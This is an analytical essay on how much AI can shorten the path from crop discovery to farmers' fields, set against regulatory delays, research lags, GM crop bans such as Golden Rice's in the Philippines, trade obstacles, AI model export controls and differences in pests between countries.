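Discovery has already become much cheaper in the GM industry. Ontario Grain Farmer's *Putting a price on plant biotechnology* (2012) describes an earlier survey, published in 2011, in which a new trait cost $136 million, including about $31 million for discovery. By the 2022 survey, the cost of discovery had fallen by three-quarters, to $7.6 million, but the average time to market had risen from 13.1 to 16.5 years.

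The registration stage grew longer over this period. According to ISAAA's *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market*, it averaged 3.7 years for crops introduced before 2002, 5.5 years in 2011 and 7.7 years in 2022. The surveys may have covered different mixes of crops, which could account for part of the increase. Times varied by crop in the 2011 survey, with canola traits taking 11.7 years and soybean traits 16.3.

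Pesticides have a similar history. Fertilizer Daily's *Crop protection R&D costs climb to $307M* (2026) describes another study that CropLife commissioned, which found that a new product takes 11.4 years to reach the market. That is about as long as in 2014, although companies now have better technology for finding and screening chemicals. The largest cost increases came from regulators' growing demands for data.

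Most of the products in these surveys were discovered before the latest AI models existed, so the surveys can't measure how much time those models will save. They do show that companies can get much better at discovery without getting products to market sooner.

### Thought, seasons and paperwork

AI can save the most time when researchers are deciding what to try next, but even discovery involves a lot of physical testing. In the 2011 survey, companies screened an average of 6,204 candidate genes, pieces of DNA and altered plants for each trait they brought to market. A model that predicted the failures could spare them much of this screening, but they would still have to test its best candidates in living plants.

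Researchers usually edit single cells and then regrow them into whole plants. Seed World's *CRISPR-Combo Speeds Gene-Edited Crop Regeneration* (2026) calls regrowth a major bottleneck. It describes a method that makes regrowth easier in potato, citrus, strawberry and poplar by switching on the plant's own growth genes. The improvement came from laboratory biology, without AI.

Breeding depends on how quickly plants reproduce. Scientists often put a new gene into a variety that is easy to work with and then cross it repeatedly with the variety farmers want. After the first cross, half of the DNA comes from the laboratory variety, and each further cross halves that share on average. After seven crosses, it is:

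(1/2)^7 = 1/128, or about 0.8 percent

At one generation a year, this takes seven years. Breeders can skip some crosses by testing young plants and keeping those with the least unwanted DNA, and AI may help them choose. But they still have to wait for the chosen plants to flower.

Speed breeding shortens the wait without AI. Breeders grow plants indoors under lamps that lengthen the day, which makes many crops flower and set seed sooner. If they got four generations a year this way, the seven crosses would take less than two years. *Seed Sector 2045* (Bruins, 2026), by a trade editor, lists speed breeding and prediction from DNA among the tools breeders could use alongside gene editing.

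Speed breeding can't replace field trials. A variety that yields well in a wet year may fail in a dry one, so breeders test it over several seasons. By Besiroglu's argument about parallel experiments, they could plant at more sites at once to sample a wider range of weather, but this would cost more and still take at least one full season.

Grapevines are an extreme case because they take years to produce mature fruit. Beghin and colleagues estimate that a new edited wine grape in France would take 19 years even under conventional rules. Identifying and building the edit takes six months of that, while field trials take 12 years. An AI system that designed the edit instantly would therefore save at most six months.

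The regulatory stages include paperwork, which AI can help with, and experiments, which people still have to carry out. Some of these experiments repeat work already done elsewhere. The paper on data transportability argues for letting regulators use field-trial results from other countries, which could save whole seasons without any new technology.

### What AI does for breeders now

Plant scientists use AI to choose where to edit a plant's DNA and to predict the results. The editing tool CRISPR uses a short piece of RNA to guide a cutting protein to the chosen place. According to the review *Beyond GMOs* (2026), AI models help design these guides, predict unintended cuts and estimate which changes will remain after the cell repairs its DNA. Better predictions should reduce the number of failed attempts.

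AI can also design the cutting protein. Researchers used a language model trained on protein sequences to generate hundreds of possible editors, tested 209 and developed the most promising one into OpenCRISPR-1. In *AI-designed OpenCRISPR-1 enables efficient targeted mutagenesis and prime editing in rice*, Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2026) used it to disable three rice genes that help bacteria take the plant's sugar. OpenCRISPR-1 changed all three genes in 85 percent of the plants, while the standard editor did so in all of them. Plants with all three edits resisted all three strains of bacterial blight tested, and plants edited with OpenCRISPR-1 passed their edits on to their offspring.

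The AI-designed editor was thus about as good as the standard one, and its main advantage is legal. It is open-source, so breeders may be able to avoid the patents that still restrict the original CRISPR tools. This could save time on licensing and allow small public laboratories to develop crops they otherwise couldn't. Gupta and colleagues didn't measure whether it saved time. They note that scientists have used CRISPR in more than 60 plant species but that only a few edited crops have reached the market. They attribute this gap partly to patents and the difficulty of adapting the tools to plants, both of which AI may help with, and partly to regulation.

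Critics doubt that AI-designed editors are much of an advance. In July 2026, a team led by Jennifer Doudna published AI-redesigned cutting proteins, some of which worked as well as or better than the natural protein. GMWatch's *AI-assisted design of novel CRISPR/Cas gene editing tools* (2026) called the results underwhelming. GMWatch campaigns against GM crops and has long argued that gene editing is imprecise. One of its objections is that the cell repairs the cut itself and can delete or rearrange DNA in the process. This problem applies to any new cutting protein, however well designed.

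Breeders can discard plants with unwanted changes, but finding those changes takes work, and regulators who share GMWatch's worry may ask for more tests. Gupta and colleagues found fewer unintended changes when they used the AI-designed protein in a more precise form of editing. They ran that experiment in isolated rice cells, so it is weak evidence of how much testing a finished crop would need.

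Breeders also use AI to predict a plant's performance from its DNA. They train a model on plants with known DNA and yields, then use it to choose among seedlings that nobody has yet grown to harvest. A standard breeding formula shows why this can speed up progress:

yearly improvement = i × r × σ / L

Here i is how strictly breeders select, r is how accurately they identify the best plants, σ is how much the plants differ genetically, and L is the number of years before the next round of crosses. Suppose field trials identify the best plants with an accuracy of 0.8 but take four years. Then r/L is 0.2. If a DNA test has an accuracy of only 0.5 but takes one year, r/L is 0.5, and yields improve two and a half times as fast. Raising the test's accuracy to 0.6 with better AI would increase that rate by another 20 percent, while halving the cycle with speed breeding would double it.

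The formula measures how fast a breeding program improves its plants. It doesn't include the time farmers then wait for trials, registration and enough seed.

Public claims about time savings often go beyond the evidence for them. Developing a variety can take a decade or more, and Swanson, Curtis and colleagues (2026) write in *Using AI to Fight World Hunger* that AI tools "shorten that timeline greatly," but they give no measurement. The headline of a Chinese newspaper report on a breeding conference in Nanjing, *AI赋能，育种周期开启“4倍速”* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), announces a fourfold increase in breeding speed. The report describes an AI agent for breeding mung beans. Even if the agent makes the breeding cycle four times as fast, the time before farmers get the beans may fall by much less.

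*Meet the First Beans Designed with Help From AI* (University of Guelph, 2026) describes the university's BeanGPT, which draws on more than 314,000 scientific articles and 40 years of breeding notes to suggest which beans to cross for a particular area. The university says a resulting "super bean" could reach farmers within a few years. This forecast comes from the program's developers and doesn't specify how long the bean would have taken without AI. *Pangenetics meets AI-powered prediction to boost crop design* (Davison, 2026) describes an earlier-stage proposal by ICRISAT, an international crop research institute, and its collaborators to combine genetics with AI prediction.

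Release dates in this field have slipped before. BAFU's *New genetic engineering techniques* (2026), a report for the Swiss environment office, notes that gene-edited strawberries announced as possibly going on sale in 2024 were still not on the market in Canada or the United States in 2025.

It is too early to know how much time today's AI will save in total. If a program that normally takes ten years to develop a variety adopted a new model in 2025, the first varieties to benefit from start to finish wouldn't normally be due until 2035. Breeders will be able to measure the effect on individual steps much sooner, such as how many fewer plants they have to grow.

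### Why farm research pays off over decades

Economists who study farm research estimate much longer delays than 16.5 years, partly because they measure how long research spending affects farm productivity. In *Research Lags Revisited*, Alston, Pardey and Ruttan (2008) compared American farm productivity from 1949 to 2002 with public spending on research and farm advice since 1890. They found that a year's spending affected productivity for at least 35 years and perhaps 50, with the largest effect around year 24.

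In simplified form, their method treats the knowledge farmers use in a given year as a weighted sum of past research:

knowledge(t) = w0 × R(t) + w1 × R(t − 1) + … + w50 × R(t − 50)

R is research spending in each year, and each w is the weight of spending from that many years earlier. The weights start near zero, rise to a peak and then slowly decline. The economists can't estimate each weight separately because spending changes little from one year to the next, so they assume a smooth curve and estimate its shape. Griliches had advised colleagues in 1979 "not to expect the data to answer such fine questions." The curve's peak and length are therefore rough estimates.

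In the typical case Alston and colleagues describe, research and development of a new variety take five to ten years or more, including the time to multiply seed and, for GM crops, to satisfy regulators. Adoption often takes another five to ten years, as farmers try the variety and breeders adapt it to other places. The benefits peak 15 to 25 years after the first spending and continue for at least another ten years. They decline when pests overcome the variety or a better one replaces it, though breeders may still use it as a parent of later varieties.

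Farmers are already benefiting during much of the 50 years, so they don't wait that long for a technology to help them. A technology that stays useful for longer also has a longer lag by this measure. The estimate averages over everything from basic genetics to practical advice, and the advice can help farmers within a year or two.

If AI eliminated the entire research and development phase, a typical variety's benefits would peak five to ten years sooner. The adoption phase would remain, though AI might shorten that too.

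Two economists found that the effects of private farm research peak after five to ten years and those of public research after 15 to 25, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's agricultural college. Companies mostly work on products close to sale, while public laboratories do more of the basic science. An AI system that improves an existing seed should therefore benefit farmers much sooner than one that discovers how plants tolerate drought.

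Studies of research in other industries usually assume much shorter lags. They commonly assume that research has its full effect immediately and then loses 15 percent of its value each year, leaving about 20 percent after ten years. Alston and colleagues call this implausible even for applied industrial research, because it leaves no time to develop a product or persuade anyone to use it. In *R&D lags in economic models*, Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025) tested the main models on long-run data for American agriculture. They preferred a 50-year lag and rejected the models commonly used in studies of economic growth. Their test covers only farming, where seasons and local adaptation add delays that a software company doesn't face. But in *Slow Magic*, Alston, Pardey and colleagues (2023) also reviewed evidence from other industries and concluded that longer lags fit there too.

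## Whether governments and trading partners allow it

Even a seed that has passed every test is useless to farmers whose government bans planting it. Most governments ban GM crops, and the bans have lasted long enough for economists to estimate their cost. Hansen and Wingender (2023) calculate that GM crops added $39 billion to the value of the world's harvests in 2019 and would have added another $69 billion if no country had banned them. By that estimate, the world got about 36 percent of the gain that existing GM crops could have delivered.

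### What the planting bans cost

The effect of GM seed is hard to isolate. Skilled farmers may adopt it first, so their bigger harvests may reflect their skill. Countries that allow it may also have cheaper fertilizer or better weather. Hansen and Wingender therefore make three comparisons at once, a method called triple differences. They compare yields before and after a country's first legal GM harvest, crops that have GM varieties with crops that don't, and countries that allow GM planting with countries that don't:

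effect = (GM-type crop's change − other crops' change, where GM is legal) − (the same difference, where it isn't)

Suppose a country allows GM cotton, and over ten years its cotton yields rise by 50 percent and its wheat yields by 15 percent. Better weather would help both crops, so subtracting the wheat figure removes the weather's effect and leaves 35 points. In countries with bans, cotton yields rise by 20 percent and wheat yields by 10 percent, so cotton gained 10 points relative to wheat everywhere for reasons unrelated to GM seed. Subtracting those 10 points leaves an effect of 25 points.

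The actual calculation uses logarithms and covers 60 field crops in 120 countries from 1986 to 2019. Before a country approved GM varieties, its yields of the four crops that have them followed the same trend as elsewhere, which supports the comparison. Ten years after the first legal harvest, GM varieties covered about 80 percent of the crop's land, and average yields were about 40 percent higher than they would otherwise have been.

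Cotton gained most because insects damage it more than they damage maize, soybeans or rapeseed. Its yields grew 4.6 percent a year faster than those of other crops. Maize gained 2.7 percent a year. The effects on soybeans and rapeseed were too small to distinguish from zero, partly because farmers were extending both crops onto poorer land.

GM seed raises yields most in warm, poor countries, because frost kills insects and weeds in colder places and richer farmers can afford other ways to control them. The estimates imply that maize yields would be 64 percent higher after ten years in a country like India, while only cotton yields would rise in a country like the United States. American farmers still plant the other GM crops because they make pests and weeds cheaper to control.

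The gain lost to the bans varies widely by crop. The last column below shows the gain already made as a share of the total possible gain. For cotton, this share is 33 / (33 + 13).

| Crop | World output lost if GM seed didn't exist | Extra output if nobody banned it | Share of potential reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 33% | 13% | 72% |
| Soybeans | 5% | 4% | 56% |
| Maize | 7% | 28% | 20% |
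| Rapeseed | 2% | 26% | 7% |

Hansen and Wingender attribute the contrast between cotton and maize to regulation. Cotton fiber is neither food nor animal feed, and growers can export it without special permission.

The $69 billion is less certain than the $39 billion because it requires a projection for places that have never had a legal GM harvest. India, for example, doesn't allow GM maize. Given the standard error on the maize estimate, the 64 percent could be anywhere between about 25 and 117 percent. Both totals also use 2019 prices, although 28 percent more maize would surely have lowered the price. But they leave out savings on pest control and any benefit from GM wheat or rice, which weren't yet on the market in 2019. An earlier study by Scheitrum and colleagues found no significant effect on yields but a large increase in the area planted. Hansen and Wingender find that the area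 was already growing before approval, and unlike the earlier study, they don't count countries where GM crops are formally legal but effectively banned.

Sub-Saharan Africa loses the most from bans on GM crops, because it is warm and poor, grows a lot of maize and cotton, and depends heavily on farming. Yet it has mostly kept its bans. This counts somewhat against Besiroglu's argument that large rewards will lead people to remove rules, though he had in mind far larger rewards than those from better maize.

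### Why the bans last

Few countries have changed their policies on GM crops. Hansen and Wingender count 29 that allowed commercial planting and another 42 that allowed only imports. According to figures presented at a meeting and reported in SEARCA's *Scientists, regulators, media push unified biotech policy*, the number of countries growing GM crops had reached 32 by 2024, and adoption had risen by only 10 percent in five years.

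Hansen and Wingender argue that a country's policy on GM crops today largely depends on how fiercely the public opposed them when the issue first came up. In Europe it came up at a bad time, during the mad cow crisis. British officials had said that beef from cattle with the disease was safe, but in March 1996 European officials finally admitted that it could kill. Paarlberg and colleagues note that American GM soybeans began arriving in European ports that month, and officials then said that the soybeans were safe too. Between 1996 and 1999, the share of people opposed to GM food rose by 20 percentage points in Britain and France.

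The approval procedure also mattered. Hansen and Wingender cite research by Eduardo Dargent and Madai Urteaga on three neighboring countries. Bolivia and Colombia allowed companies to run field trials while regulators assessed the risks, and both countries authorized GM crops before opposition spread from Europe. Peruvian law required companies to finish one step before starting the other. The longer process gave opponents time to organize, and Peru banned GM crops instead of authorizing them.

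This explanation comes from case histories, and a government may choose the slower procedure because it already distrusts the technology. But the explanation does show why bans have outlasted some of the original arguments for them. Monsanto's first patents expired years ago, and Hansen and Wingender consider the fears about human health unfounded.

An AI system that prepares applications faster could therefore do more than save months if it gets a product to regulators before opposition forms. It wouldn't have helped in Peru, where the law set the order of the steps. A government that hurries a decision to avoid a public argument also risks the kind of distrust that followed mad cow disease.

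### What opponents object to

Many opponents care less about the science than about who owns the seed. Masipag, a network of Filipino farmers, scientists and campaigners, opposes a new GM rice with extra iron and zinc. One of its officers, quoted in Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), warned that corporate GM crops would replace traditional seeds and leave small farmers in debt. Masipag also argues that children lack iron because their parents are poor, and that higher wages would help the children more than a "techno-fix."

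The warning about debt has some basis. A speaker quoted in ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) said that GM maize seed in the Philippines costs roughly twice as much as ordinary hybrid seed, but also found that it raised productivity by 30 percent. A farmer who borrows to buy the seed and then loses the crop to a typhoon is worse off than one who planted cheaper seed. Monsanto also sued farmers it suspected of infringing its patents, and people remembered the company as a maker of Agent Orange, which American forces sprayed on forests and crops in the Vietnam War.

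The warning about corporate ownership applies less to the iron and zinc rice, because the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), a government body, developed it with the International Rice Research Institute. According to Grist's *Golden Rice*, some critics reply that charitable crops are a Trojan horse, because a country that accepts one GM crop for the sake of its children will find it harder to refuse the next one from a company.

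Opponents on ecological grounds feared that pollen might carry weedkiller resistance into wild plants, that insects might evolve to tolerate the Bt protein, and that Bt pollen on milkweed might kill monarch butterflies. Paarlberg and colleagues report that science academies, including Europe's, had rejected these fears by 2004. Weeds did become resistant to Roundup, but not by crossing with the crop, as opponents had expected. Farmers had sprayed so much Roundup that resistant weeds survived and multiplied.

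Most of these objections are specific to seeds, such as the concern that crops will cross with their wild relatives. But objections to patents and corporate power also apply to AI-discovered medicines, probably more strongly, since the companies with the best AI systems are among the largest in the world.

### Golden Rice

Opposition explains only part of Golden Rice's slow spread. Golden Rice is a GM rice that produces beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds more than 250,000 children a year. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer had the idea in the late 1980s, according to The Poultry Site's *Philippine Department of Ag gives nod to nutritious GMO 'golden rice'* (2021). The encyclopedia article *Golden Rice* records that they got it to work in 1999, with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, and published the result in 2000. The International Rice Research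 Institute took the first license a year later.

Supporters say activists then kept Golden Rice from farmers for two decades, and that millions of children died as a result. They mainly blame Greenpeace, which says its campaign isn't what kept the rice off the market. The Conversation's *The Philippines has rated Golden Rice safe, but farmers may not plant it* sets out both positions. Protesters did destroy a trial plot. But even without the protests, few farmers would have wanted Golden Rice for most of its history. World Economic Forum's *What's stopping genetically modified golden rice from feeding the world?* (2016) reported that researchers were still struggling to breed versions that yielded as well as the rice farmers already grew. It also called the likely benefit to children's health uncertain.

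Permission later became the main obstacle for Golden Rice. PhilRice lists favorable safety assessments by Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States in 2018 and by the Philippines in 2019. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to allow farmers to grow it, about 22 years after it first worked in the laboratory.

Less than three years later, on April 17, 2024, the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and for an insect-resistant eggplant. Masipag, Greenpeace Southeast Asia and others had petitioned the Supreme Court in October 2022 under a procedure that protects Filipinos' constitutional right to a healthy environment. The Court of Appeals cited the lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' impact, Bautista reported in the *Philippine Daily Inquirer*. In August, according to a later *Inquirer* report, the court upheld the ban on both crops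 but modified other parts of the ruling.

No amount of testing could meet that standard. If *n* people eat a new food and none of them is harmed, we can be 95 percent confident only that the risk is below about 3/*n*. A trial with 3,000 people would rule out a risk greater than one in 1,000, and a trial with three million would still leave a possible risk of up to one in a million. Better AI predictions wouldn't reduce the risk to zero either. The judges have reason to be cautious, because a plant that has spread into the environment is hard to recall, but a court that requires full certainty will forbid anything new.

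PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. In December 2025 the court was still reviewing the case, the ban remained in force, and even government projects to prepare for planting had stopped, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). In June 2026 Davao Today referred to Supreme Court rulings that exposed flaws in the country's safety rules, but it didn't date them or report that the ban had ended. The court has reversed itself on GM crops before, halting field tests, planting and imports in December 2015 and withdrawing that decision in August 2016, according to ISAAA's *USDA GAIN Releases Philippine Biotechnology Update* (2016).

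Meanwhile, the same institute's iron and zinc rice has moved ahead. PhilRice applied for permission in October 2025 and received its planting permit about six months later, on April 27, 2026 (PhilRice, 2026). The institute still has to register varieties and test the rice's effect on nutrition. Filipino farmers also grow GM maize on 741,000 hectares. The Philippines therefore has a widely grown GM crop, a newly approved one and a banned one under the same regulator. Four provinces or islands, among them Bohol and Negros Occidental, have their own bans.

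The seed industry has tried to influence the judges. ISAAA, which promotes biotech crops, and the seed company Bayer held a workshop for judges and others in September 2025, while the Supreme Court was reviewing the ban. A year later, ISAAA held another with CropLife Philippines, an industry association, and took members of the judiciary to a seed factory. ISAAA presents these events as scientific education, but critics of corporate influence can reasonably cite them as an example.

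### When trading partners object

A government may refuse a new crop it wants because of how foreign buyers might react. Hansen and Wingender report that Mexico permitted GM soybeans in 2012 but immediately withdrew the permission because honey producers feared losing sales to the European Union. Bees carry pollen from soybean fields into honey, so a crop that benefited soybean growers would have hurt beekeepers.

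Many African governments ban GM crops partly because they export food to Europe. A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. If a new variety raises the harvest by a fraction g, and a share s of the crop goes to foreign buyers who would then cut their price by a fraction d, farmers as a group gain only if:

(1 + g) × (1 − s × d) > 1

If the harvest grows by 10 percent and farmers export 30 percent of it, they earn more unless foreign buyers cut their price by more than about 30 percent. If the country eats all its own maize, foreign buyers shouldn't matter. Fear of such a price cut is reasonable for an export crop, but it is a weak reason to ban maize that never leaves the country, unless European buyers would start to suspect the country's other crops.

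Farmers can also lose a market because of a seed they never planted, since grain from many farms mixes in the same silos and ships. If one farm in 20 grows a trait and a shipment combines grain from 50 farms, the chance that the shipment contains no grain with the trait is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. American regulators approved MIR162, an insect-resistant maize trait from Syngenta, in 2010, and farmers began growing it before China had approved it. In late 2013 China began rejecting American shipments that contained it. China approved the trait in December 2014. Farmers and grain companies sued Syngenta, which agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle most of the claims.

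After losses on that scale, a cautious company waits for every large importer to decide before it sells the seed anywhere. If there are five such importers, each with an independent 80 percent chance of deciding within three years, the chance that all five decide by then is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. The slowest regulator effectively determines when farmers everywhere can buy the seed, so AI would have to speed up all five decisions to bring the launch forward reliably.

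A country that bans only the planting of GM crops still gets the cheaper grain, but its own farmers lose business. China imported no soybeans in 1995 and now buys about a third of the world's soybean production, much of it GM. Its own farmers weren't allowed to grow GM soybeans during the period Hansen and Wingender studied. They find that countries export more of a crop after approving its GM varieties, which offsets part of the global losses from the bans. A country that also bans imports pays more for food and discourages farmers abroad from planting GM crops.

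Drugs and software mostly avoid this problem. If Brazil approves a pill and Japan doesn't, Brazilian patients can take it without putting Brazil's exports at risk. AI-designed seeds would face the same trade obstacles as other seeds. An AI-designed pesticide or food additive might too, since traces of it could turn up in exports.

### Six conditions for acceptance

Paarlberg and colleagues offer a checklist for predicting which crops the world will accept. They give six "success factors" and score three kinds of crop on them:

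| Success factor | High-yielding varieties | GM crops | Genome-edited crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide agreement that more food is urgently needed | Yes | No | Partly |
| Obvious, immediate benefit to farmers | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Trust in the institutions behind the seed | Yes | No | Yes |
| No new fears about food safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| No organized environmental opposition | Yes | No | No |
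| No simple test that detects the change | Yes | No | Yes |

The high-yielding varieties arrived when bestsellers were predicting mass famine in India. By the time GM crops arrived, food had become cheap, and the share of foreign aid going to farming was falling, from 18 percent in 1979 to 3.5 percent in 2004. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth didn't exist when the first Green Revolution wheat reached India but were powerful by the mid-1990s.

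Genome-edited crops score better than GM crops largely because editing is cheap enough for universities and public institutes, and because most edited plants contain no foreign DNA. Their benefit to farmers is less clear. Of 80 edited varieties in development in the United States, more than half were meant to improve quality or shelf life, traits that matter more to shoppers and supermarkets than to farmers.

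Paarlberg and colleagues predict that edited crops will spread more widely and quickly than GM crops did, but less so than the high-yielding varieties. The six-factor checklist sensibly summarizes the history, but two past cases are too few to show which factors mattered. Golden Rice failed even though it came from public institutes and charities. The factors also describe technologies rather than countries, so they can't explain why Colombia accepted crops that Peru refused, and they omit trade, which seems to have been decisive in Mexico.

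### Genome-edited crops since the forecast

When Paarlberg and colleagues wrote in 2023, governments were already adopting the kind of rules they favored. Argentina had decided in 2015 that a gene-edited plant without a new combination of genetic material didn't count as a GM crop, and Brazil, Chile and several of their neighbors followed. China, India and the Philippines adopted similar exemptions in 2022, although China and India had approved hardly any GM food crops. Nigeria and Kenya did much the same. New Zealand, South Africa and the European Union regulated edited crops as strictly as GM ones. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2018 that its GM law covered edited crops.

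The European Union has since changed its law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, dated June 17, 2026, divides plants made with "new genomic techniques" into two categories. Category 1 plants have limited changes that ordinary breeding could also have produced, and the rules treat them much like conventional plants. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and stay under the GM rules. ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* adds that member states can still ban planting category 2 plants, that organic farmers may use neither category, and that the law also covers imports. The regulation takes effect in 2028.

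The governments that adopted the law wanted more secure food supplies, less dependence on imports and fair competition for European companies, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026). Organized opposition remained strong but did not stop it. The French campaign site Inf'OGM describes the law as deregulating the vast majority of "new GMOs" and notes that Parliament passed it without any changes.

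The European Commission's *European Parliament adopts new rules genomic techniques plants* explains that the law excludes plants that tolerate weedkillers or kill insects from category 1. Almost every GM crop that farmers grow has one or both of these traits, which gave farmers an obvious and immediate benefit. Europe has therefore allowed edited crops while keeping out the kind that spread fastest elsewhere. Crops edited to resist drought or disease may appeal to farmers just as much, but few have reached the market.

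England moved earlier, making its own rules for "precision-bred" plants after Britain left the European Union. These rules spare edited crops the GM requirements if ordinary breeding could have produced them. They may not last, because the United Kingdom and the European Union agreed on a common food and farming area at a summit on November 20, 2026. *UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements* (Fella, 2026) describes this as ongoing British alignment with EU rules. The preamble of the European Commission's draft *Agreement Between the European Union and the United Kingdom* lists GM organisms among the subjects on which Britain will follow EU law, except in areas the agreement specifically exempts. The agreement takes effect in March 2028, according to *UK-EU SPS agreement* (Harvey, 2026). *Has agri-food innovation taken a bullet?* (Morrison, 2026) reports that England's system will stay until 2028, that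 its future after that is uncertain, and that the EU's rules are stricter.

Britain was legally free to keep its looser rules, but it has put them in doubt because food exporters wanted fewer border checks. The same trade pressure could help edited crops elsewhere. An African government that avoided GM crops for fear of losing European customers has less reason to avoid category 1 plants, which Europe will soon treat as ordinary ones.

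The forecast has been right about the rules so far. Nobody can yet say whether it is right about farmers, because the most important new law doesn't apply until 2028. It may also be wrong that GM crops won't spread further. Morrison (2026) reports in *Could gene editing open the door to broader GMO acceptance in Europe?* that Bayer suggests Europeans who get used to edited crops may come to accept GM ones. This is partly a hope, since Bayer sells both, and it seems less likely given that governments rarely change their minds in Hansen and Wingender's history.

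### Scoring an AI-designed medicine

Paarlberg and colleagues apply their checklist only to crops, but it can be adapted to a drug. Rentosertib is a good example because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis.

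Three factors strongly favor the drug. Existing drugs only slow the disease, so hardly anyone would dispute the need for a better one. Patients will worry about side effects, but an AI-designed pill is chemically an ordinary pill, so it raises no new kind of fear. No organized movement campaigns against such drugs.

Two factors partly favor the drug. A farmer can see that a field has no weeds, but a patient whose lungs are declining more slowly than expected may notice nothing, and doctors need a trial to detect the benefit. Trust is also mixed, since many people distrust drug companies but trust their own doctor. The remaining factor counts against the drug. Any competent laboratory can identify the molecule, so a government could easily keep it out.

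That makes three items firm, two partial and one missing, the same score as genome-edited crops. The match is a coincidence, and other people might score trust or visible benefit differently. The checklist also omits approval before sale, which matters most for a medicine. Governments let farmers plant most conventionally bred seeds without a safety review, but they forbid every new drug until its maker proves that it works, so even a drug with a perfect score would need years of trials. The exercise does suggest that AI-designed medicines are unlikely to face the kind of lasting political ban that stopped GM crops. AI-designed vaccines might score worse, because some people already campaign against vaccines and healthy people don't notice the benefit.

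### Controls on AI models

The American government has begun to restrict the most advanced AI models themselves. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine top models for up to 30 days before release, and said that it created no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that companies now need permission in practice.

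China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft would restrict companies from running certain models abroad but would not restrict foreigners' access to them through websites and apps. The draft also exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance.

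Like the GM bans, these controls let one government's decision remove a working product from a market. If each new model has to wait for a review that starts only when the model is ready, the controls also resemble Peru's procedure more than Colombia's.

GM bans differ from the American and Chinese controls on AI in several ways. The bans mostly come from countries that want to keep a foreign product out, while the AI controls come from countries that make the product and worry about who else might get it. The AI controls are meant to protect security rather than consumer safety. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, but some GM bans have lasted for decades. An ordinary seed also has to cross a border before a farmer abroad can use it, while a scientist in Kenya can use a model that runs in China without anyone exporting it.

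More importantly, the controls apply to AI systems, not to what people discover with them. If an American laboratory uses a restricted model to design a malaria drug, no export rule on the model stops the drug from reaching Malawi. Malawi's drug regulator could block it, but would judge it by the same standards as a drug from any other source. The controls could still affect which discoveries people make. A breeder in Nairobi who can't use the best models may have to wait for a foreign company to take an interest in East African maize, much as farmers in Alabama had to wait for seed companies to breed a hybrid for them.

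## Whether an innovation suits and pays the people who would use it

Farmers in Kenya already depend on what researchers elsewhere choose to study. The maize stalk borer, a caterpillar found across sub-Saharan Africa, destroys an estimated 10 percent of Kenya's maize every year. It doesn't live in the United States, where the worst maize pest is the corn rootworm. In *Who Benefits from Technological Progress*, a 2021 Harvard article, the economist Jacob Moscona counts 5,334 biotechnology patents on the rootworm and the European maize borer, another rich-country pest, but five on the stalk borer.

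A government can approve a seed that does its farmers little good. To benefit them, the seed also has to withstand local pests and weather and earn them more than they spend on it.

### Pests that differ from country to country

The proteins in Bt maize kill an insect only if they bind to particular receptors in its gut. This spares most other insects, but a protein chosen for American pests may also do little against African ones. In South Africa, many stalk borers are now resistant to Bt maize. A newer kind of maize kills rootworms by switching off a gene they need. CGIAR reports that it could save American farmers billions of dollars a year but is unlikely to benefit farmers elsewhere directly.

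Moscona and Sastry (2022), in *Inappropriate Technology*, tested whether differences in pests hold back other crops too. They used a database that lists where 4,951 crop pests and diseases occur and which crops they attack. For each crop and each pair of countries, they calculated:

mismatch = 1 − common / √(n1 × n2)

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of pests that attack the crop in each country, and "common" is the number found in both. If one country has 40 maize pests, another has 90 and they share 30, the mismatch is 1 − 30/60, or 0.5. The mismatch ranges from 0 for countries with identical pests to 1 for countries that share none.

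Moscona and Sastry then looked at 458,034 registrations of plant varieties in 62 countries. Breeders have to register a variety separately in each country where they want legal protection, always under the same name, so the records show where it went. Distant countries may exchange fewer varieties for reasons unrelated to pests, such as language or the cost of doing business, so Moscona and Sastry rely on differences between crops. India's wheat pests are slightly more like America's than Brazil's are, but its sugarcane pests are much less like America's than Brazil's are. If pests matter, India should get relatively fewer American sugarcane varieties.

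They find that pest mismatch reduces the number of varieties crossing the border by 30 percent for the typical crop and pair of countries. Among pairs that exchange at least some varieties, their estimate implies that having entirely different rather than identical pests would reduce the number by about 70 percent. Most of the harm comes from mismatch with the few countries that develop the most varieties of a crop, so a country loses little if its pests differ from those of a neighbor that does hardly any breeding.

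The registrations leave out much of Africa, where plant varieties often have no such legal protection. But surveys of small farms in eight African countries support the same conclusion. They suggest that improved seed would be 14 percent more common if local pests matched those in the main breeding countries. The average rate of use was only 17.9 percent, so even then most farmers wouldn't use improved seed. Other obstacles must therefore matter more.

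Moscona and Sastry also simulate a world in which breeders know as much about neglected pests as about those of rich countries. They calculate that the present gap in knowledge lowers average farm productivity worldwide by 58 percent and accounts for 15 percent of the difference between more and less productive countries. Closing the gap would therefore multiply average productivity by about 2.4 (1/0.42) but leave most of the difference between countries. They call the scenario intentionally extreme, and its results are better treated as a rough guide than as a forecast.

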